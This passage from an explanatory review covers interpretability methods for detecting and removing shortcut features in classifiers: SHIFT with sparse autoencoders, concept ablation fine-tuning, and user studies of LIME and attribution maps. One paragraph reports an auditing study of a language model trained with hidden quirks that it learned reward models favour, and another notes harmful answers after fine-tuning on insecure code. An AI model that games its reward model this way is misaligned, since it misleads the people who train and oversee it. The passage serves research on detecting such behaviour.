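CFKD had help from a teacher, which the other methods lacked. In real use the teacher would be a human expert, but here it was another network, trained on data in which the shortcut did not predict the class. Its verdicts were in effect labels for cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and developers usually cannot get such labels. A human teacher would have had to judge 4,000 pictures, four altered versions of each of 1,000 images. CFKD's success is therefore good evidence that such labels are valuable, but weaker evidence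 that explanations alone can correct a classifier.

The other four methods need to know which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender also ran them with estimates from a technique that groups images by their attributions. The technique gave usable groups for only five of the nine datasets, and even for those they had to search through many settings while knowing what they were looking for. On the hair photographs, it often grouped images by background colour instead of gender. On some tissue images, it picked out a black bar that appeared in only one class. Both may have been further, unplanned shortcuts. With estimated groups, RR-ClArC left the follicle classifier at 68.8%, worse than before the correction.

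These four methods also depend on exceptions, images in which the shortcut points to the wrong class. Fully ambiguous data contain none, so DFR and Group DRO cannot run on them, while CFKD can create its own. Most of the datasets had eight training images and two validation images in each of the rarest groups. With two images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and Delzer and Bender found that this made validation accuracy unreliable for choosing settings or deciding when to stop training.

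## Experiments on inspecting and removing features inside language models

When the data contain no such exceptions and the classifier is built on a language model, researchers can try splitting the model's internal activity into features that a person can understand, then switching off the ones the person rejects. The main experiment of this kind, from 2024, was also Marks's first attempt at his problem of behaviourally identical classifiers.

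### How people read a sparse autoencoder

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Pythia-70M, the model in the 2024 experiment, is tiny by current standards and uses lists of 512 numbers. People can rarely say what one of these numbers, called a neuron, stands for, because it tends to respond to many unrelated things.

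To get more readable units, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each list $x$ as a sum of features:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $v_i$ and a strength $f_i(x)$ that depends on the token and its context. The constant $b$ is the same for every token, and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, but on average no more than about 200 are active at once. This sparsity comes from the training loss, in which $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of $x$:

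$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, with $\lambda = 0.1$. The training texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general text.

The features that training produces are numbered, not named, so a reviewer has to guess what each one means. The reviewer looks at the passages where the feature is most active and at the tokens that become more or less likely when it is switched off. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. Another was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

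Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate how interpretable such features were, from 0 to 100. In the biography task described below, the 30 most influential features averaged 81.5 and the 30 most influential neurons averaged 36.0. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8. The ratings measure how clear a feature seemed to raters, who could still be wrong about it. They often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns.

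### The SHIFT experiment

SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming, uses these features to review and repair a classifier. Marks and colleagues tested it on professional biographies. Their training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They averaged Pythia-70M's activations over each biography and trained a logistic regression on the averages to tell the two professions apart.

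They then tested this classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The classifier had mostly learned to recognise gender, since its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62% of the time.

SHIFT tries to correct this without using any male nurses or female professors from the dataset:

1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous data, and list the most influential ones.
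2. Read each listed feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features by setting their strength to zero.
4. If accuracy has suffered, retrain the logistic regression on the same ambiguous data with those features still switched off.

In step 1, the influence of feature $i$ on a biography $x$ with correct label $y$ is

$$m(x \text{ with } f_i = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x),$$

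where $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If switching off a feature lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, the feature's influence is $\ln(0.9/0.6)$, or about 0.41. The autoencoders involved have more than 500,000 features between them, too many to switch off one at a time. Marks and colleagues therefore estimated the influences from slopes, averaged over ten points between each feature's actual strength and zero, much as Integrated Gradients does for inputs.

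This produced a list of 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, most of which detected gendered pronouns or names. The remaining 12 included features for nursing and for science and academia. The table shows the results on the balanced test set. The last column gives each classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession, worst group |
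|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Similarity to 20 chosen words | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

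After retraining, the classifier was as accurate as one trained on balanced data. Gender still predicted every training label, so any proxy for gender that remained after the ablation would have helped the classifier fit those labels. Its predictions matched gender only 52% of the time, close to chance, which suggests that little usable information about gender remained.

The table's first two columns also show how accurate each classifier was on the kinds of people in the training data, male professors and female nurses. Every answer about a male nurse or a female professor matches either the profession or the gender, never both, so the two columns add up to the accuracy on male professors and female nurses plus 50 points. That accuracy was about 99% for the original classifier, 92.5% after ablation and 95% after retraining. A developer who compared the three on the available kind of data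 would have kept the original.

Two of the comparisons used information that the reviewers did not have. In one, Marks and colleagues used the balanced set's gender labels to pick the 55 features that contributed most to recognising gender. Ablating these gave the same average accuracy as ablating the features the reviewers chose, but lower accuracy in the worst group. Perhaps some of the 55 also carried information about profession, and a reviewer would have kept those.

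They also wanted to repeat the whole review with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences and to tokens in sentences with capital letters or numbers, which does not show whether it helps to recognise gender or profession. Even neurons chosen using the gender labels gave much worse results than features chosen by people.

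A simpler approach measured how similar the model's activity for each biography was to its activity for 20 words, such as "nurse", "hospital" and "tenure", and gave the classifier only those similarities. This works only if developers can name in advance what the classifier should use.

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that doesn't require knowing the shortcut beforehand. But the people who read the features had built the dataset, so they knew gender was the shortcut. An uninformed reviewer might well have objected to gendered pronouns too, since they are easy to recognise, but the experiment did not include such a reviewer.

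### When the list is incomplete

A reviewer can remove only the features on the list. The autoencoders of 2024 failed to reproduce 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activity, and a shortcut could be in the part they missed.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) measured how much an incomplete list of features can matter by cutting each autoencoder from 32,768 features to 4,096. After ablation, the classifier's predictions matched profession 80.5% of the time and gender 68.2%. Accuracy in the worst group was 48.6%. Retraining did not improve the average, presumably because the classifier could still use information about gender that no listed feature captured.

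To fix this, they specialised the autoencoders by training them further on about 8 million tokens of text from the Pile similar to five example biographies. With the cut-down autoencoders, accuracy then reached 89.6% for profession and 78.8% in the worst group. With full-sized autoencoders, specialisation raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%, but the difference shrank to half a percentage point after retraining.

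The gain for full-sized autoencoders may be overstated. Muhamed and colleagues used the gender labels of the balanced set to choose which features to ablate, and used profession accuracy on additional labelled data to choose how many. Their figures for ordinary autoencoders are identical to those from the 2024 experiment, in which people chose the features, so some of the difference could come from how the features were chosen.

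The list also depends on chance, because two autoencoders with the same design and training texts can learn partly different features if they start from different random weights. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combine the features of several autoencoders into one longer list. They either train the autoencoders separately or train each new one on what the earlier ones failed to reproduce. They report that the combined lists were better for removing shortcuts than the list from a single autoencoder. The second method should produce fewer duplicate features for a person to read.

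### Language models as reviewers

Reading 67 features by hand is feasible, but reviewing many classifiers would take people a long time. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human reviewer with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wanted a benchmark for autoencoders, on the grounds that a better autoencoder should allow a cleaner removal of the shortcut. Their score is

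$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{original}}},$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy for profession and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ belongs to a classifier trained on the correct labels. By this measure, the human review of 2024 scored (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, before retraining.

For each feature, the language model was given the five passages that activated it most among 10,000 samples of web text, and the five tokens it promoted most. The model was asked to summarise these, discuss them briefly and score from 0 to 4 how closely the feature related to each concept, such as gender or nursing.

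The researchers labelled 60 examples and compared their labels with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If both sides had called half of the features gender-related, a kappa of 0.44 would mean they agreed on 72% of them. The researchers had already reworded the instructions after studying disagreements, so agreement on new features could be lower.

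The language model's typical mistake was to give a score of 0 to a feature that was related to a concept. In a real review, missing a gender-related feature this way would leave part of the shortcut in place. To reduce these mistakes, Karvonen and colleagues counted a feature as related to a concept if it scored 1 or more.

Autoencoders that scored well with the language model's judgements also tended to score well without them (a correlation of 0.81). The version without the judgements takes only seconds, which makes it attractive as a benchmark. But it uses gender labels to choose features, so it cannot replace a reviewer when those labels are missing.

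Karvonen and colleagues also found that a larger language model, Gemma-2-2B, did not make the same mistake as Pythia-70M. The table gives accuracies on balanced data, before and after ablation.

| Model | Professions | Gender before | Profession before | Gender after | Profession after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Professor or nurse | 77% | 72% | 52% | 91% |
| Pythia-70M | Architect or journalist | 86% | 63% | 53% | 88% |
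| Gemma-2-2B | Professor or nurse | 64% | 86% | 83% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect or journalist | 69% | 80% | 94% | 55% |

Classifiers built on Gemma relied mainly on profession, although the training data were just as ambiguous. In some training runs they learned almost nothing about gender, so the researchers had to change the settings to produce a reliance on gender that the benchmark could test removing. For Gemma, they then reversed the task and ablated profession features to help the classifier recognize gender. The "after" figures are the best that any of the autoencoders achieved, and identifying the best autoencoder required balanced labels.

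A reviewer would therefore have been wrong to expect every Gemma classifier trained on these biographies to rely on gender. The share of sound candidates depends on the underlying model and even on training settings.

By 2026, researchers were using language models to review image classifiers as well. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Without using an autoencoder, they split the weights of CLIP's attention heads, which move information between regions of an image, into separate directions and described each direction with a few phrases from a dictionary. The phrases for one direction included "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "southern california".

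The researchers tested the method on Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds. A language model, GPT-5-mini, judged which descriptions were relevant to the task, and the researchers removed the directions related to backgrounds. Overall accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7%, and accuracy in the worst group rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of random directions slightly lowered both.

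CLIP had not been trained on the bird pictures, so this was not a shortcut learned from ambiguous data. Gentile and colleagues also knew from the start that backgrounds were the problem. The method worked less well for some concepts. When they removed directions related to nudity and violence, the share of unsafe text queries that returned the matching safe image in the top ten results rose only from 29.3% to 29.5%. A version of CLIP trained for this purpose reached 46.3%.

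### Removing a concept during training

SHIFT repairs a classifier that already relies on the shortcut. Helena Casademunt and colleagues (2025) moved the removal into training, with a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. Before it starts, somebody interprets directions in the model's activity and marks the unwanted ones. During training, the software then removes everything that lies along a marked direction $v$ of length 1:

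$$x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v$$

If $x = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $v \cdot x = 2$ and $x' = (0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $v$. Removing the whole component along $v$ is more thorough than setting one autoencoder feature to zero, because other features can point partly in the same direction. Since the unwanted concept is unavailable during training, the model cannot learn to use it from the training examples.

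The researchers tried the method on multiple-choice questions in which a misleading cue pointed to the right answer during training. They also tried it on language models fine-tuned on examples of insecure code, because this fine-tuning can lead a model to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When the researchers removed the unwanted directions during training, the models still learned to write insecure code but produced up to ten times fewer harmful answers than models trained in the usual way.

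The second result extends the idea from classifiers to models that write text. A reviewer still has to recognise the right directions, and a model could learn the unwanted behaviour through a direction nobody marked.

### Texts that separate gender from profession

SHIFT uses no biographies of male nurses, but the Pile presumably contains many texts about male nurses and female professors. The autoencoder may have learned separate features for gender and profession from those texts, which may also have helped the reviewers tell the features apart. If so, SHIFT depended on cases that distinguish the two classifiers, even though nobody had labelled them for this task.

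Marks replies that the reviewers could have interpreted the features about as well from the ambiguous biographies alone. A feature that is active only on female pronouns looks like a gender feature in any collection of texts. The ambiguous biographies could not rule out a feature for "female pronouns that refer to nurses", but he considers that reading far-fetched. He concedes that ruling out such readings could be harder with larger models and subtler behaviour. He did not report an experiment that tested this.

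His reply covers reading the features but not training the autoencoder. Suppose two concepts always occur together at the same token, each with strength 1 and in perpendicular directions. Two separate features would add $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ to the training loss. A single merged feature pointing halfway between them could reproduce the same activity with strength $\sqrt{2}$, adding only $0.1 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.14$. Training an autoencoder only on ambiguous data would therefore favor merging the concepts, and a reviewer could not remove one without the other. In biographies, pronouns and nursing words usually occur at different tokens, so the autoencoder might still have kept them separate.

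Marks's formal problem permits the use of general text, as in SHIFT, but such text may be less useful for other tasks. Many passages separate gender from profession, but few may separate a rare medical sign from the type of scanner that recorded it. The method of Gentile and colleagues doesn't need example texts or images to describe a direction, although CLIP itself learned its concepts from a huge collection of captioned images.

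### Simpler methods that did better

In several tests published in 2025, sparse autoencoders performed worse than simpler methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained classifiers to detect harmful requests. A linear classifier that used the model's activity directly did better than classifiers that used autoencoder features, including on kinds of request absent from the training data. The team then made autoencoder research a lower priority. On AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, autoencoders were uncompetitive both at detecting concepts in text and at steering what a model writes.

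Most of these tests supplied labelled examples of the concept in question. Marks himself argued in 2025 that when developers can observe a fault in a model's behaviour, ordinary training will probably fix it better than inspecting the model's internals. He expects inspection to help when developers cannot get the right data. For example, if all X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the others from a second, a classifier may learn to recognise the hospital rather than pneumonia. Collecting better data could mean moving sick patients between hospitals.

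SHIFT beat the simpler method based on 20 words, which used the same ambiguous biographies. But it wasn't compared with an even simpler method, which is to delete names, pronouns and other gendered words from the biographies and train a new classifier. A developer who had noticed that gender was the shortcut could have done this. Autoencoders would have a clearer advantage if the shortcut were harder to delete from the text, or if nobody had suspected it before reading the features.

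The losses are also stronger evidence against autoencoders than against reviewing internal features in general. Gentile and colleagues got a readable list without an autoencoder, and concept ablation fine-tuning can use directions from other sources, such as the main directions along which the model's activity varies.

### Truth and belief

Marks expects SHIFT to fail completely on some harder problems. For example, one classifier might judge whether statements are true and another whether clever people believe them. The two agree on all statements that people can reliably check. A reviewer inspects the features of both and finds one that is active on "Paris is the capital of France" and inactive on "Paris is the capital of Spain". This feature could represent "true" or "what clever people believe".

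More passages wouldn't settle the question, because the two readings differ only where clever people are wrong. To use such a passage, the reviewer would have to know that those people are wrong, which is the knowledge the reviewer lacks. Reviewing features therefore has the same problem as reviewing whole classifiers, as long as people interpret a feature by what activates it and what it promotes, because they are still studying only inputs and outputs.

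One possible solution is to study how a feature interacts with others. A feature for people's beliefs might depend on features for who is speaking or how much that person knows, while a feature for truth might not. It would be a warning sign if a classifier used a feature for the questioner's cleverness to decide what the answer is, and not just how to phrase it. Marks and colleagues automatically mapped such connections for thousands of behaviours of Pythia-70M, but had no good way to measure how reliable the maps were. It is still unknown whether the maps help people understand a feature.

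Marks's other answer is to look for cases where the unwanted classifier must use something easy to spot. In his example of the diamond in the vault, the unwanted classifier must represent the cameras for every input, while he thinks the intended one doesn't need to consider them at all. A reviewer would only have to check whether the answer depends on features about cameras, which should be much easier than telling truth from belief. Marks proposed this as a test for the whole field and said he would worry about the usefulness of current tools if they failed it.

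An experiment that he and others published in 2025 gives the idea some support. They trained a language model to show odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. They also taught it that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, favour these habits. Auditors could have taken the habits for unrelated quirks, but inside the model they depended on a representation of flaws in reward models. Internal features thus revealed a common cause, although some methods that used only the model's behaviour also worked well.

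The camera case may be less clear-cut than Marks suggests. A sound classifier that takes camera footage of the vault as input might need camera features too, to detect tampering with the cameras. A reviewer who rejected every classifier with camera features would then reject the intended one, so the reviewer would have to find out what each classifier uses those features for.

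## Studies of people judging classifiers by their features

The people who read the features in the SHIFT experiment had built the dataset, so they knew gender was the shortcut. In practice, reviewers often don't know what is wrong with a classifier, or whether anything is. Researchers have studied both situations, usually by training a classifier with a deliberate flaw and asking people whether they would use it. People have done best when the flaw was easy to see and they could compare the classifier with a better one. When they had to judge a single classifier without knowing its flaw, explanations tended to make them unsure, but many still did not reject it.

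### Choosing between two classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues ran several experiments with LIME, which explains a prediction by listing the words or image patches that affect it most. The first used a computer program in place of a person. The researchers took reviews of books and DVDs, labelled positive or negative, and added ten meaningless features. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so it helped to predict the label. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both classes and was useless. The researchers then trained pairs of random forests, which combine many decision trees, and kept the pairs whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%.

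The program marked every meaningless feature in the explanations of each classifier's predictions for a few validation reviews. It then counted how many of each classifier's predictions would change without the marked features, and chose the classifier with the lower count. Across 800 runs, it chose correctly more often with LIME than with a simpler method, which deletes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes. The explanations therefore contained information about the classifiers that validation accuracy did not. But the program could identify every meaningless feature it encountered, which is the hard part of the task for a person.

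A person can read only a few explanations, so the choice of examples matters. Ribeiro and colleagues choose them by how many important words they cover. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight of word $j$ in the explanation of message $i$, the importance of the word and the coverage of a set $V$ of messages are

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |w_{ij}|}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_{j \text{ appears in } V} I_j.$$

Suppose "Posting" appears in 100 explanations, "Host" in 25 and "Re" in nine, always with a weight of 1. Their importances are 10, 5 and 3. The software might first pick a message whose explanation contains "Posting" and "Host", for a coverage of 15. A second message with the same two words would add nothing, while one with only "Re" would add 3. Picking the message that adds the most coverage each time always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. But a shortcut that affects few predictions has low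 importance, so a reviewer with little time might never see it.

For the next experiment, the researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants had to choose between two versions of the classifier for newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism. The researchers had trained one on the original messages and the other on the same messages after removing many features that they did not expect to work elsewhere. They also collected 819 web pages for each class to test how well the classifiers worked outside the newsgroups.

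| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Each person saw both classifiers' explanations of six messages side by side, with up to six words in each explanation, and said which classifier would perform better in the real world. The researchers tried four versions of the display on 100 people each. With every version, people were good at picking the cleaned classifier, even though the other one had higher held-out accuracy. They did best with LIME explanations of messages chosen for coverage.

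The question implied that one classifier was better, though it did not name a flaw. People need no training in machine learning to prefer a list of religious words to one with "Posting" and "Host". Participants also saw only messages and explanations, so they did not have to weigh a classifier's odd words against its five-point lead in held-out accuracy, as a reviewer would.

The explanations still seem to have helped. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, participants in a 2014 study by Groce and colleagues looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on newsgroup messages without noticing the serious problems in the data.

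### Deleting words and retraining

In another experiment, closer to the full process of feature review, Ribeiro and colleagues asked lay people to improve the worse of the two newsgroup classifiers. Ten people each read explanations of ten messages, with ten words per explanation, and marked words to delete. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people. After one more round they had 250 classifiers.

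Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants did not know these pages existed. Each round took a participant 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under 11 minutes. The participants removed about 200 words along each path when the software chose messages for coverage, and 157 when it chose them at random. Of the 200 words, 174 were selected by at least half of the participants and 68 by all of them.

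Such strong agreement could also mean that people shared the same mistaken beliefs, but the web pages provide an independent check. The task was easier than an ordinary review in that the researchers asked for words to delete, so nobody had to decide whether the classifier had a flaw. Deleting a useful word by mistake probably did little harm, since a classifier can usually rely on others.

### Wolves on snow

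In the best-known experiment in the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, selected so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's predictions, including a husky on snow that it labeled a wolf and a wolf without snow that it labeled a husky. The researchers asked whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions and answered the questions again.

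| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nobody had told the students about the snow, and almost half of them thought of it from the pictures alone, though they also considered other possibilities. The students answered the same questions twice, and there was no comparison group that only looked at the pictures again, so some of the change in their answers may have come from seeing the pictures a second time.

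This directly measures the false acceptance rate, which fell from 37% to 11%. In the earlier example of a noisy review, that drop would raise the share of acceptances that are right from 51% to 78%. But the study had only 27 people, so the data are compatible with a final rate from about 2% to 29%.

The students also never judged a sound classifier, so the experiment can't distinguish learning to recognise a bad classifier from becoming suspicious of all classifiers. It therefore can't show whether the students would still have accepted 90% of the sound ones, as that example assumes.

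### Judging dog classifiers for sale

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, included a sound classifier in their study. Their 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each classifier, they saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and attribution maps, which display a picture's attributions as an image. They rated whether the classifier was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

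Besides the sound classifier, the study had four faulty conditions:

- The researchers trained a classifier on randomly assigned breeds.
- They reset the last layer of a trained classifier to random weights.
- They applied the sound classifier to breeds it had never seen.
- They trained a classifier on pictures in which each breed always had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees.

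The participants firmly rejected the first three, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. In the last condition, the test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures, so the classifier could get the breeds right by using the shortcut. Participants therefore had to rely more on the maps. The table gives their average ratings for three kinds of map. SmoothGrad, one of the three, averages the input gradients of many noisy copies of a picture.

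| Kind of map | Sound classifier | Shortcut classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely mainly on predictions and fail to identify faulty classifiers from attributions. That seems too pessimistic for the shortcut. With two of the maps, participants rated the shortcut classifier more than 1.5 points lower than the sound one, and most said the map had not highlighted what they expected. They evidently used the maps, even if some would still have sold the classifier.

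With Integrated Gradients, people rated the shortcut classifier slightly higher than the sound one, and liked the sound one less than they did with the other maps. A reviewer's verdict can thus depend as much on the explanation method as on the classifier. The instructions, as the researchers describe them, did not mention any flaw, but the listed reasons participants could choose included "the map did not highlight what I expected", which may have prompted them to check the background.

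People may also have relied on the predictions because many could tell when a dog breed was wrong. People who cannot check the answers, as with many medical images, might pay more attention to the maps, but the researchers leave this open.

### Telling reviewers about the flaw

The second study, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), directly tested what happens when the reviewer doesn't suspect a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They randomly split the participants into two groups and told only one group about possible shortcuts. Both groups rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale, this time for reliability.

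Some participants saw only predictions. The others saw predictions with one of three kinds of explanation:

- SmoothGrad maps.
- TCAV scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as floppy ears, that somebody has defined with example pictures.
- The training pictures with the most influence on a prediction.

The table gives the median ratings.

| Display | Sound classifier, not told | Sound classifier, told | Shortcut classifier, not told | Shortcut classifier, told |
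|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without an explanation, the uninformed group gave both the shortcut classifier and the sound one a 4. With any of the explanations, they gave the shortcut classifier a 3, which meant they hesitated but did not reject it. Among informed participants, only those with TCAV gave the shortcut classifier a median below 3. Adebayo and colleagues therefore conclude that none of the methods helps people detect a shortcut they have not heard about, and that only TCAV helps them detect one they have.

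Among participants with TCAV, those who knew about shortcuts rated both the sound classifier and the one using a shortcut a point lower than those who didn't, so the difference between the two classifiers stayed at one point. The information may have made people stricter without making them better at telling the classifiers apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. The influential training pictures had a similar drawback, since people who saw them gave every classifier a 3.

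Knowing about shortcuts did not help participants who saw only predictions, without explanations. They gave the shortcut classifier a higher median rating than the sound one, possibly because the shortcut produced correct answers on the pictures they saw.

### Why suspicion matters

The computer experiments in the 2022 paper suggest why an unsuspected shortcut is hard to find. The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands and added one of three signals to the pictures of one age group: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They measured a network's reliance on a signal by adding it to pictures that the network had not assigned to that group:

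$$P\bigl(f(x \text{ with signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \ne j\bigr)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer and $j$ is the group with the signal. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if adding the signal changed its answer to $j$ in more than 85% of cases, and as normal if this happened in at most 10% of cases for every signal and group.

Each kind of explanation works only if the reviewer makes a suitable choice beforehand. To find the hospital tag with attribution maps, the reviewer has to look at pictures that contain a tag and ask for an explanation of the age group associated with it. With TCAV, someone has to define "hospital tag" as a concept. If the reviewer tests only bones and joints, normal and shortcut networks get similar scores. With influential training pictures, the reviewer has to start from a picture with a tag. A reviewer who doesn't already suspect the tag may do none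 of these things.

Software can propose concepts by cutting pictures into segments, but this helps only if it isolates the right part. In the longer version of *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, the software isolated the tag in only a quarter of the pictures tested, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Some shortcuts were hard to see even for a reviewer who knew about them. The researchers compared attribution maps with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut, using a visual similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The score was between 0.65 and 0.81 for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, depending on the method. For the blurred background, it was between 0.13 and 0.21, which they regard as weak at best.

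Attribution maps could also lead a reviewer to reject a sound network, as with the watermarks on cats and dogs. When the researchers added the tag to pictures given to a normal network, which did not rely on the tag, the maps still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal map for a shortcut network.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a different view. According to its full title, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. The paper proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation can do this, but it measures what the explanations make detectable, and a person may not notice all of that.

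### A general warning

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, gave 59 people from a university's participant pool a general warning that flaws exist, without naming a specific one. The participants rated a simulated classifier that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger.

After each answer, participants saw five other pictures that supposedly activated the classifier in a similar way. All five repeated any feature of the original picture that the classifier was using, while only two or three repeated a feature it was not using. Three features were relevant to danger (the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced and what they were doing), and the fourth, the background, was not. The researchers combined the four features in every possible way over 128 trials, and participants rated the classifier's performance from 0 to 100.

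| Feature | Average rating when repeated | Average rating when varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

A good reviewer should have preferred varied backgrounds, because a repeated background meant that the classifier might fail at another location. An instruction video had used the example of recognising a dog to explain that if the five pictures are too similar, the classifier might not work on other images. Even so, 40 participants (67.8%) rated repeated and varied backgrounds within five points of each other, 14 (23.7%) preferred repeated backgrounds, and only 5 (8.5%) preferred varied ones.

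The preference for repetition was clearest when the classifier got important things wrong. When the five pictures all showed the same action but varied in distance and direction, participants gave significantly higher ratings if the background was the same, even though the classifier might have been using the background instead of the relevant features. When the classifier used all three relevant features, the background made no difference to the ratings.

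Müller and Klausing suspect that participants answered an easier question, whether the background matters for danger, instead of whether the classifier should use it. Participants may have decided that the background doesn't matter and ignored it. A reviewer who reads a list of features this way would skip the entries that should cause concern.

The wording of the task may have contributed. Participants rated how well the classifier had done its job, and a repeated background doesn't make its answer about the current picture any worse. More people might have applied the warning if the researchers had asked whether the classifier would work at another railway line. The repetition was also unusually obvious, because the same background appeared in all five pictures. In real use, a reviewer might have to notice a subtler pattern, such as that all the pictures come from the countryside or show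 sunny weather.

### Too much trust and too much detail

Exact information about a model doesn't guarantee that people will notice its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with linear models that predict house prices. The longer version of *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* summarises their 2018 preprint as finding that people struggled to find the models' mistakes even when they could see the weights. The preprint's published version, from 2021, reports that people who saw the inside of a model were worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who didn't, apparently because there was too much information to take in.

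Professional data scientists also have trouble using common interpretability tools. In a study by Kaur and colleagues (2020), many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' graphs showed.

Adebayo and colleagues cite two other studies of attribution maps, with mixed results. In one, the maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited help in predicting its answers to new pictures. In the other, a large study of lay people and experts, Giang Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found the maps no more effective than showing the most similar training pictures.

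### Shorter lists

If people have too much to read, one remedy is to train a classifier that uses fewer features. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, did this by replacing only the last layer of a network. In the image network they used, the earlier layers turn a picture into 2,048 features, and the last layer adds these up with a separate set of weights $\beta$ for each class. The researchers kept the earlier layers and trained a new last layer to minimise

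$$\text{loss} + \lambda\Bigl(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_i \beta_i^2 + \alpha\sum_i |\beta_i|\Bigr).$$

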